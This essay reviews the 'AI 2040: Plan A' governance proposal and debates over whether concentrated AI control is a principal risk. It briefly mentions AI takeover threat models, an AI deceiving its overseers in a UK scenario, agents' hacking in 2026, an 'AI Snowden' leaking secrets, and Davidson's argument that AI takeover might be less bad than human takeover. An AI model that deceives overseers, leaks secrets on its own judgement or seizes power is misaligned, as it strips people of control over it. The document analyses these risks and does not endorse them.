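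Alexander gives several reasons not to go slower. Arms-control agreements eventually break down, as New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, did. Somebody could use the missing 1.5% of chips for a secret project. At the end of 2025, that share would have been about 300,000 H100-equivalents, or a sixth of what OpenAI was using. Plan A calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Better chips and methods might eventually let much smaller groups build dangerous AI.

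The plan would ban companies from training new open-weight models after 2030, because nobody can add safeguards to a model once others have copied it. Companies would publish their methods instead, so any company with enough compute could build an equivalent. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports the plan's forecast that about ten companies, in three to six countries, would have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute by 2035. If exactly ten such companies held all the compute, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be between 1,000 and about 1,560, below the American threshold for a highly concentrated market.

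### Compute permits and the citizen's dividend

Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* explains that governments would limit how much new compute and how many robots companies could add, and would auction permits for them. The proceeds would fund a citizen's dividend. Suppose a robot would earn a company $50,000 a year after all its other costs. If permits were scarce, the company might pay nearly $50,000 a year for a permit, so most of the profit would go to the public. Companies could also trade compute permits, so the permits would go to whoever could use them most profitably.

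This partly answers Albrecht's objection that taxes on capital discourage investment. Governments would be limiting the number of machines anyway, so charging for the permits need not reduce that number further.

The permits would also limit each country's growth to one doubling a year. Without a common limit, one country could quickly outgrow the other. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of the American economy to China's would increase about ninefold in a decade (1.25¹⁰ ≈ 9.3).

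The scenario's economy still changes faster than any in history. Output grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33. According to Webull's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*, 60 million AI agents run continuously at 20 times human speed in 2033, equivalent to 1.2 billion people thinking without a break. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid work. The dividend begins at $25,000 per person a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035.

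Alexander says these amounts are adjusted for extreme deflation, which presumably means they show what the payment could buy at today's prices. If prices fell by 95%, for example, a payment of $80,000 would buy as much as $1.6 million does today. As in *AI 2027*, most people still couldn't afford Manhattan penthouses, because everyone would have the same dividend to bid with.

Even after this adjustment, the dividend grows much faster than the economy is allowed to:

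Dividend, 2033 to 2035: $1.6 million ÷ $25,000 = 64 times

Output over two years at the growth limit: 2 × 2 = 4 times

The government links the dividend to the production of compute, which explains part of the difference. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Davidson quotes figures from the plan that imply the world's compute grows about eightfold between the start of 2033 and the start of 2035. The government must also be paying out a much larger share of what the country produces. American output is now about $88,000 per person. If it doubled in each of the five years to 2035, it would reach $2.8 million, and the dividend would be more than half of that.

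The other published figures are easier to reconcile. Webull puts the 2035 dividend at $1 million rather than $1.6 million. A payment growing eightfold a year would cover that gap in under three months, so the two figures could describe different times in the same year. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes a footnote that says world output grows "200x orders of magnitude" in the 2030s. This must be a slip for 200 times, because the same footnote says the average person's real wealth also rises about 200-fold. Growth of 70% a year for ten years would produce a 200-fold increase, and that rate is within the limit.

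Kokotajlo expects companies to have little chance to manipulate elections, because many of them would sell similar AIs and regulators would make them disclose what they had trained those AIs to do. These safeguards would protect voters less well from the government, which would have great power over people without jobs if it distributed more than half of the economy's output.

### What people outside the United States receive

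Other countries that join the deal get access to the AIs, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth, but their citizens receive a smaller dividend than Americans do. A commenter in *Job less utopia* says the only reason given for the difference is plausibility, so the proposal is not claiming that foreigners need or deserve less. *AI 2040: Plan A* assumes an American government that makes only good decisions, yet it apparently considers it implausible that this government would pay Nigerians as much as Americans.

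Even a smaller dividend could end poverty. If output per person in sub-Saharan Africa rose 200-fold, in line with the world average, it would go from about $2,000 today to $400,000, a quarter of the American dividend in 2035. But the poorest countries could gain far less than the average.

### Who decides at each stage

| Stage | Who decides | What limits them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From about 2030 | The American and Chinese governments set the ceiling together, and each regulates its own companies. | Each can inspect the other's data centres and stop its chips. |
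| After other countries join | The same two governments; the others are observers with little or no vote. | The others can refuse to cooperate. |
| From about 2040 | Aligned AIs control the highest powers of the state, such as nuclear weapons. Human governments decide everyday policy. | The values people have given the AIs. |

In the United States, control would be much broader than under the committee in *AI 2027*, because Congress would share in decisions and the public could see the research. Chinese citizens and most other countries would have no comparable say, even though the scenario gives countries outside the United States and China 45% of the world's compute by 2040, compared with 35% for the United States and 20% for China. Alexander calls the other countries' inclusion "a nice gesture" that isn't strictly necessary, because none of them can do much with AI. That claim would be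 harder to defend once they had nearly half the compute.

"AI 2040: Plan A" would entrust AIs with the highest powers, on the view that humans would by then be the greater danger. If a president attempted a coup or ordered a nuclear attack for no reason, the AI in charge of the missiles would refuse. The same arrangement might protect China's rulers from a popular revolution, unless people had agreed beforehand on which changes of government were legitimate. Alexander expects each country to give its AIs its own values or leave the choice to companies and individuals. The AIs would then settle conflicts through bargaining that people couldn't follow.

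This step would be the hardest to reverse, since people could keep control of policy only as long as the AIs let them. Plan A would therefore delay it indefinitely if nobody had solved alignment.

### Whether Washington and Beijing would agree

Both governments might fear uncontrolled AI and still refuse the deal, because they also care which of them is stronger. Inspections can show whether a government is keeping its promises, but they can't make it willing to agree to a deal. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that Plan A appeals to China by giving it American research and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment.

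Friedman also doubts that either government could do what the plan requires. An American president would need Congress, the courts and private companies to cooperate, and a formal treaty would need the Senate's consent. China's government would have to open military-linked facilities to foreign inspectors. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would want something in return for their help with chips. According to the plan's own assessment, core work on verification has not started or is behind schedule.

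Alexander replies that China would accept because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. Kokotajlo argues that the United States, though ahead, has its own reasons for restraint. He says superintelligence could turn on its owners and could help a president become a dictator, whereas nuclear weapons are very unlikely to do the first and are of little use for the second. He also points out that the United States and the Soviet Union coordinated closely during the Second World War, even while Soviet spies were stealing American nuclear secrets.

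These arguments would persuade a president who already feared losing control of AI, but would do little to persuade one who mainly feared losing to China. A president who hoped to use AI to stay in office would have a reason to reject the deal. Friedman would begin with narrower agreements, such as crisis hotlines and limited inspections of civilian data centres. Kokotajlo has moved partly towards this view. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same, because slower American progress would also slow the Chinese companies that build on it.

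A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks nationalisation is more likely. The government already has legal powers to direct industry, many voters dislike AI companies, and a promise to take them over is simpler than a promise to negotiate a treaty. The reader also doubts that a government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands. Nationalisation would make it easier for an American president to offer China inspections, since the government would own the laboratories. But it would remove the competing American companies that Plan A relies on to spread power.

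### What happens if the deal breaks down

Davidson compares the compute that builds up during the slowdown to dry tinder. In the scenario, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. AI 2040 estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast.

If the deal collapses in 2033: 5² = 25 times as fast

If it collapses in 2040: 5⁴ = 625 times as fast

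An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A government that broke the deal could also use published methods that the agreement had banned as too dangerous.

"AI 2040: Plan A" proposes a safeguard called "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese forces, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working unless the other kept sending permission. If either country caught the other cheating, it would destroy the other's data centres.

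Davidson doubts that China would carry out the threat. China would lose its own data centres, and only the chips that countries keep in storage would be left. The United States would have ten times as many of those as China, whereas before the destruction it would have less than twice as much compute. Both sides would also have to destroy the factories and robots that could quickly replace the chips, which would mean destroying most of their economies. Hardly anyone would have a job by then, and the dividend would depend on compute, so this would also wipe out most people's income, which a government that answered to voters would find extremely difficult to do.

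One of Davidson's remedies is to let reliable AIs destroy the data centres without human approval, which would give them part of the state's power well before 2040. He leans towards banning new chips and chip factories instead, at least at first, and letting AI improve slowly through better software. Software is easier to steal, though, and the resulting models might reason in ways people can't read. But a government could add chips later, whereas it would struggle to get rid of chips it had already allowed.

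Davidson also worries that a failed deal would leave China much closer to winning the race than it is today, and that a Chinese victory could produce a single global dictator. He still thinks that slowing AI down is sensible and that the plan would reduce the risk of AI takeover more than it would increase this danger.

### Whether the chip rules would amount to surveillance

Several critics called the plan an "Orwellian dystopia". Alexander replies that the rules would apply mainly to chip factories, large buyers and data centres, which would have to register and accept inspections. He compares this to American rules for factories and pharmacies that handle addictive medicines. He guesses that regulation of chips would go from about average for an American industry to heavier than in 95% of industries.

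Ordinary people could keep their phones and laptops. Training one leading model would take an estimated 5–10% of the world's phones and laptops, too many to assemble in secret. If production roughly doubled from its current level, governments might tax the devices or require them to use chips that couldn't train AI.

Alexander admits that the ban on new open-weight models would be a real loss of freedom. He also worries that a government might adopt the ban without making companies publish their methods. The United States already gets foreign companies to block American users, so a government that could do this and also ban open-weight models could leave its citizens with only the AIs it approved. The publication requirement would therefore have to take effect before the ban or at the same time.

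A more basic objection is that superintelligence isn't coming soon, so there is no reason to sacrifice much to delay it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes this as the loudest complaint. Alexander answers that nobody expects governments to adopt the plan until 2028 or 2029, when the danger should be clearer, and that until then he wants only cheap and reversible steps. His answer is reasonable, but governments that wait for clear evidence may not leave enough time to build the monitoring equipment.

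### The authors' own odds

According to Rodriguez and Cox, the authors put the chance that governments will adopt Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. Friedman reports individual estimates of 3–15%, which may be lower because they refer to a narrower version of the plan. Lawfare, a website about law and national security, reports that Kokotajlo has since changed his estimate.

Kokotajlo thinks there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopted the plan. He compares this to "playing Russian roulette with everyone", but recommends the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse. If he is right about that 15%, and the chance of adoption is between 5% and 20%, the chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe is between about 4% (0.05 × 0.85) and 17% (0.20 × 0.85).

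The 15% may be too low. Friedman cites Plan A's estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the deal would collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years. Even if every catastrophe followed such a failure, a 15% risk would mean that only about 31% of failures ended in catastrophe (0.15 ÷ 0.48). Yet Kokotajlo thinks AIs are more likely than not to turn on people under current conditions, and Davidson argues that a race after a failed deal would be more dangerous than today's. These estimates are consistent only if many of the failures would be mild or governments would actually destroy the data centres.

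## Whether concentration is itself a principal risk

Plan A would slow AI development and spread it among about ten companies. Some people who fear the same catastrophes would instead put the most advanced AI under a single project, because every extra developer is another chance for something to go wrong. The two sides disagree partly about how bad it would be for a few people to control AI, and partly about which other dangers that control would increase or reduce.

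### Three claims about concentration

Some people consider extreme concentration of power a catastrophe in itself, even if everyone stays alive and well fed. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents such concentration as half of a dilemma. An AGI that could dominate humanity might pursue its own goals and take over. If it reliably obeyed people, whoever commanded it would have more power than anyone in history, and plausibly no human can be trusted with that much. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay on the blog Windows on Theory, also rejects rule by "a small group of unelected humans", however rich everyone else is.

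Others argue that concentration makes other disasters more likely. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the software entrepreneur Andy Konwinski argues that a few secretive companies will miss dangers that a larger community of researchers would catch. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add that if everyone depends on the same few models, one flaw can cause failures everywhere.

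Others believe that concentration protects people from something worse. This is easiest to argue if the main danger is misuse by many actors. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2019 that some future invention might let small groups devastate civilisation, and that stopping them might require far stronger policing and global governance. The risk of AI takeover supports concentration less directly, because concentration helps only if a careful developer could avoid a takeover that a hurried one would cause. On the view Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares present in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, even a single careful project would kill everyone.

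### The case for a single project

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission wanted the United States to acquire it first, but there are also safety arguments for a single project.

With ten developers, any one of them could cause a disaster. A single Western project would also have no Western competitor to beat, so it could delay a model for more tests. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) notes that pooling compute might lengthen the American lead over China. A project that was a year ahead could spend nine months on safety and still finish first.

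Security might improve as well. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites research by the think tank RAND which found that companies may be unable to stop powerful states from stealing their models without government help. She takes no position on whether the United States should create a single project, but describes how to make one less dangerous:

- Technical staff would report on the models at regular intervals, whenever training grew by a set factor, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list of warning signs.
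- Both staff and leaders could stop the work in an emergency.
- A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could refuse permission to train a new model.
- A separate team would prepare for theft, threats of war and attempts by insiders to seize power.

For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system for urgent intelligence that the American government set up in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time urgent messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The board's power to refuse permission matters more, though, because fast warnings are useful only if somebody acts on them.

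### Why Forethought leans against it

Davidson and Hadshar, who also worked on *AI-Enabled Coups*, wrote Forethought's note. Their best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but they call this very uncertain.

They doubt that a single project would lengthen the American lead by much. China might respond by pooling its own resources, blockading Taiwan or trying harder to steal American models. The project might also be slow and bureaucratic, although someone who mainly feared AI takeover would see that as an advantage. And if the government had created the project to beat China, its leaders would find it politically difficult to stop and let China catch up.

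The effect on security is similarly unclear. One project would have fewer systems to defend than five, but its models would be a more valuable target. The government could instead help several companies improve their security, or require them to.

Davidson and Hadshar are more confident that a single project would concentrate power. Rival developers can recognise each other's wrongdoing and have a motive to expose it. They also have to sell their best models or lose customers to each other, which gives everyone else access to advanced AI. A single project would remove both protections and would probably work more closely with the White House. The government could require it to let other companies adapt and sell its models, but whoever controlled the project might later drop that requirement. Hastings-Woodhouse's board has the same weakness, because it would have to restrain people who might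 become powerful enough to ignore it.

However, Davidson and Hadshar also assume that the government could regulate competition among several companies reasonably well. By late 2026 the White House had produced only a voluntary accord. Several companies racing under weak rules could be much more dangerous than the well-regulated competition Davidson and Hadshar assume.

A project run by many governments would at least keep a single president from controlling it. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines this idea. In a Forethought podcast, Hadshar discusses a coalition, modelled on the international satellite organisation Intelsat, that would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than a weapon. But Forethought's *AGI and World Government* warns that if AI improved fast enough, the first successful project could become a world government without anyone planning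 it. A coalition would spread control among its members but leave outsiders with no rival project.

### The case for spreading AI

Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people launch cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, but he objects that a few companies now decide who may work on the best models and which research they may do. His example is an Anthropic policy that could secretly make the company's AI less helpful to people who seemed to be using it to train competing systems. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers complained, but Konwinski thinks the company should never have assumed the decision was its to make.

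Konwinski compares AI to the early internet, which telecoms and computing companies might have turned into a closed system. Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee instead helped create shared standards that anyone could build on. Most universities can't do the same for AI because training a leading model costs billions of dollars. Konwinski therefore proposes a research commons, funded by governments, philanthropists and companies, that would give independent researchers large amounts of compute and access to the best models. He admits that it could not match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes that having less money would push it towards new ideas.

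Konwinski says that safety comes from "error correction", as in medicine and aviation, where experts learn from mistakes by discussing them openly. This is a good argument for letting outsiders study AI, but a weaker one for letting anyone use it without limits. Aviation investigators publish their findings, but pilots and aircraft need licences. Error correction also works only if someone survives the mistake to learn from it.

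Open release spreads control more widely than a commons does, because anyone can study and adapt the model. But users can also remove its safeguards, and nobody can monitor everyone who runs it.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue for making society more resilient rather than restricting who has AI. They point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a salesman from a fraudster. An email provider can look for suspicious senders and links, and its defences work whichever model wrote the message. Restrictions tend to fail once a single capable model leaks, and they leave society dependent on a few companies.

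How well spreading access to AI protects people depends on the danger. The Windows on Theory essay predicts that AI will help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, because it makes bugs easier to fix and could give a small hospital a round-the-clock security team. Its prediction for biological weapons is less certain. Defenders can screen orders for synthetic DNA and develop vaccines faster, but these defenses take time to set up, so restricting what models will answer could be worthwhile in the meantime. It may therefore make sense to spread AI's cybersecurity abilities while restricting its most dangerous biological ones.

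### How a remedy for one failure can worsen another

The Windows on Theory essay describes a conflict between controlling AI and distributing it. If a government restricts the best models to trusted institutions, they become harder for terrorists to misuse, but journalists, courts and ordinary citizens also lose some of their ability to check what those institutions are doing.

Other remedies have similar drawbacks. A company that immediately deletes customers' conversations protects them from surveillance but may miss someone designing a weapon. An AI that refuses to help a dictator protects democracy, but an AI free enough to expose or obstruct its own government could also act on mistaken judgements. The essay therefore opposes building an "AI Snowden" that would leak secrets when it thought this was right. Pausing AI could give safety researchers time to catch up, but it could also keep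 today's leading companies in front, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty favoured countries that had already tested bombs.

In the essay, the most likely route to disaster is a "hot mess" in which several problems make each other worse. In one illustration, people blame AI for job losses and oppose new data centres. Compute becomes scarce, so companies reserve it for their richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in an attack, and the US government panics and stops the public release of new models, so only the developers and the national security agencies can use the best AI. China responds with a secret project of its own, and eventually one side believes it has a temporary advantage and strikes first. The ban on public release makes another terrorist attack less likely but contributes to a war.

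The essay's writer has ties to OpenAI, which benefits from selling AI widely, though the writer does not speak for the company. *The future of AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite starting point. In its "Decentralised mayhem" ending, a company publishes a powerful model with safeguards that are supposed to survive any modification. In December 2027 a group of researchers removes them, and criminals use the uncensored versions to attack shops, shipping networks and city governments. Governments then ban the publication of large new models. Small businesses have to buy protection from companies that sell closed models, so an attempt to spread AI strengthens those companies.

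In both stories, misuse frightens governments into concentrating control. Better defences against misuse could therefore also help keep power dispersed, even though neither story describes them as a measure against concentration.

### How official and research bodies treat concentration

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which helps British officials test their policies, rates five scenarios from 1 to 5 for distribution and security. A high distribution score means many companies and countries compete to build the best AI and everyone can afford it. A high security score means AI stays under human control and malicious use is rarer and less severe.

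| Scenario | Who has the leading AI | Distribution | Security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow Burn | The United States, by a narrow margin | 3 | 4 |
| Open Frontier | Many companies and countries | 5 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | Several American companies | 3 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | Two American companies | 1 | 4 |
| Take-Off | A partnership between the US government and leading companies | 2 | 1 |

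The Open Frontier and Transformation Economy scenarios fit the idea that spreading AI makes it less safe. Take-Off does not, because the partnership that controls the best American AI is racing against China and ignores signs that its AI is deceiving it. Merging the American companies ends the race between them, but the more dangerous race with China continues. These scores are assumptions, because the scenarios are illustrations and the office does not estimate how likely they are.

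The office does expect the market for leading models to remain highly concentrated towards 2030, while slightly older capabilities become cheap and widely available. It worries mainly about inequality and British dependence on the United States. In the Transformation Economy scenario, profits flow abroad and unemployment reaches recession levels, even though the AI is fairly safe. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) raises the same concern about the European Union, arguing that it may have to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI and economic decline relative to its rivals.

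The Centre for Future Generations is more worried about the concentration of power itself. It warns that AI could concentrate power on an unprecedented scale among developers, chip suppliers and data centre owners. In an ending called "silicon blackmail", a handful of companies become too powerful even for governments to challenge. But the Centre also says that open-weight models need strong defences against misuse.

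The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, gave market concentration its own section in January 2025. That section focused on the risk that one faulty model could disrupt many organisations at once. The 2026 edition has no such section, and its chapter on risks to society as a whole covers jobs and human autonomy instead.

### A model with invented numbers

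A simple model shows why people who agree about the dangers can still disagree about the number of developers. Suppose each developer has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, such as losing control of its AI. Suppose also that the chance of entrenched rule by a small group is 20% with one developer and 2% with ten. If all these events are independent, the chance that at least one of them happens is:

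One developer: 1 − 0.98 × 0.80 ≈ 22%

Ten developers: 1 − 0.98¹⁰ × 0.98 ≈ 20%

Having ten developers is slightly safer. But if each developer has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, one is much safer than ten:

One developer: 1 − 0.95 × 0.80 = 24%

Ten developers: 1 − 0.95¹⁰ × 0.98 ≈ 41%

The ranking changes when the chance per developer is about 2.2%. Nobody has measured these probabilities, and expert guesses about AI disasters differ by far more than the gap between 2% and 5%.

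The result also depends on the assumption that developers fail independently. If alignment is hard, it will probably be hard for everyone, and developers who use similar methods may fail together. In the extreme case, either all ten cause a disaster or none does. If the chance of that disaster is 5%, the total risk with ten developers is only about 7% (1 − 0.95 × 0.98), well below the 24% with one.

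Competition could increase the risk of disaster by making each developer less careful. Suppose a developer on its own has a 2% chance of disaster, but each of ten competitors has a 4% chance. If the disasters are independent, the total risk with ten developers is about 34%, compared with 2% for one.

In the model, a disaster and entrenched rule are also equally bad. Suppose entrenched rule were only half as bad, and each developer had a 2% chance of causing a disaster. Counting a disaster as 1, the expected harm would be about 0.12 with one developer (0.02 + 0.5 × 0.20) and 0.19 with ten (0.18 + 0.5 × 0.02). One developer would then be better, although something would be more likely to go wrong than with ten.

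### Whether human rule would be better than AI rule

Entrenched human rule might be half as bad as an AI disaster, or worse than one, depending on what each ruler would do. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, though he presents this as a rough note.

Davidson expects the average AI to live up to human moral standards better than the average person does. He argues that evolution and ordinary life often reward selfishness in people, while developers try to reward AI only for good behaviour and can watch an AI in training much more closely than anyone can watch a person.

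Even if AIs had better values than people on average, an AI takeover could be worse than a human one, because the average AI or person wouldn't seize power. Suppose people's values score 50 out of 100 on average and AIs' score 70, but AIs' scores vary much more. If only those with scores below 30 seize power, the people who do so might average 25 and the AIs only 5.

Davidson thinks this effect is weaker than it looks. An AI that takes over has clearly failed to accept human control, but it could still have fairly good goals. A person who takes over is likely to be unusually selfish, and he thinks a person is also more likely than an AI to be cruel or vengeful. He also expects an AI capable of taking over to avoid catastrophic blunders, though a human ruler could avoid them too by following AI advice.

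He admits that future AIs may be less kind than the ones he had in mind. Developers may train them mostly on automated tasks that reward finishing the job, such as writing software. An AI trained this way might use the world's resources for something people would find almost worthless. The hacking by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in 2026 is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

Davidson also judges how each ruler would use the whole long-term future, including whatever AIs might create without people. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has good reason to disagree with him, because most dictators want living subjects and an AI might not need any. In the LessWrong discussion of his note, one commenter recalled that several people on the forum had already concluded that human takeover was probably better.

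### What the expert ranking shows

The expert survey by Saeri and colleagues gives some support to treating concentration as a principal risk. Centralised power was among its five most severe risks, along with dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, and false information. The experts estimated that practical precautions would reduce the chance of catastrophe from competition and false information to 10% or below, but that the chance from centralised power would stay above 10%. This suggests that they doubt such precautions would do enough about concentrated power. One expert quoted in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" because the organisations that build AI are often best placed to benefit from it.

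The survey can't show whether concentration is worse than AI takeover or misuse, because its categories overlap. According to MIT Sloan, the dangerous capabilities category includes harm from misuse, from AI with the wrong goals and from centralised power. An expert who feared a dictator with superintelligence could therefore have expressed that fear under either dangerous capabilities or concentration.

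### Several developers under common rules

A government could also choose a number of developers between one and ten. Davidson thinks even two would help a lot, so three might reduce the chance of entrenched rule to, say, 6%. If each developer has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk in the invented model is then about 12%, and at 5% it is about 19%. Both totals are lower than with one developer or ten. But if three developers reduce the chance of entrenched rule only to 15%, the totals rise to 20% and 27%. Three would then be no better than ten if each developer's disaster risk is 2%, and worse than one if it is 5%.

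Common rules could also reduce the risk from each developer. Governments could require the same tests, security and incident reports from every company, and order all of them to pause at the same danger signs. No company would then lose business by being careful. Forethought's note adds that competition can encourage safety, because companies look for flaws in each other's systems and want to appear responsible to their customers.

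The main weakness is that whoever enforces the rules gains power over every developer. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 showed how quickly one official can take a model away from the public. Legislatures, courts and the press would therefore need AI good enough to check the regulator's reasons. The Windows on Theory essay warns that the American Congress and courts have adopted AI much more slowly than the executive. It might also help to let one agency order a short pause but require a court or Congress to approve anything longer.

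### Wide use with restricted weights

The other middle position is to let almost everyone use the best models while developers keep the weights and watch for misuse. The Windows on Theory essay favours this. Its example is a North Korean intelligence officer who wants to use an American model for an illegal operation. He may as well try if the worst that can happen is a refusal, but he has a good reason not to if the request might expose the operation.

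Monitoring on this scale could become a tool of surveillance. The essay suggests giving only AI monitors access to the conversations, with strict rules about what they may report. This would protect privacy better than letting employees read them, but people would still have to trust whoever wrote the monitors' rules. Independent auditors could check those rules and test whether the monitors followed them.

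The essay also argues that an AI too dangerous for the public is probably too dangerous for the armed forces or for training its own successor, because those uses are riskier and a failure inside a secret project may go unnoticed. This is a strong argument against assuming internal use is safe, but it doesn't show that public release is safe, since a billion users will include many more people who want to cause harm than a laboratory's staff will.

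Restricting weights works only while nobody else publishes an equally capable model. Open-weight models have recently been months behind the best closed models, so the restriction mainly gives defenders a head start. That could be enough time to repair software, but probably not to prepare for a new biological weapon.

Broad access would let far more people benefit from AI and use it to check on the powerful, but developers would still control their models. Competition between developers would limit that control, as would a law requiring them to give notice and a reason before withdrawing a service. Developers could also publish the weights of older models once defences against them were in place, giving users a fallback that no company or government could switch off.
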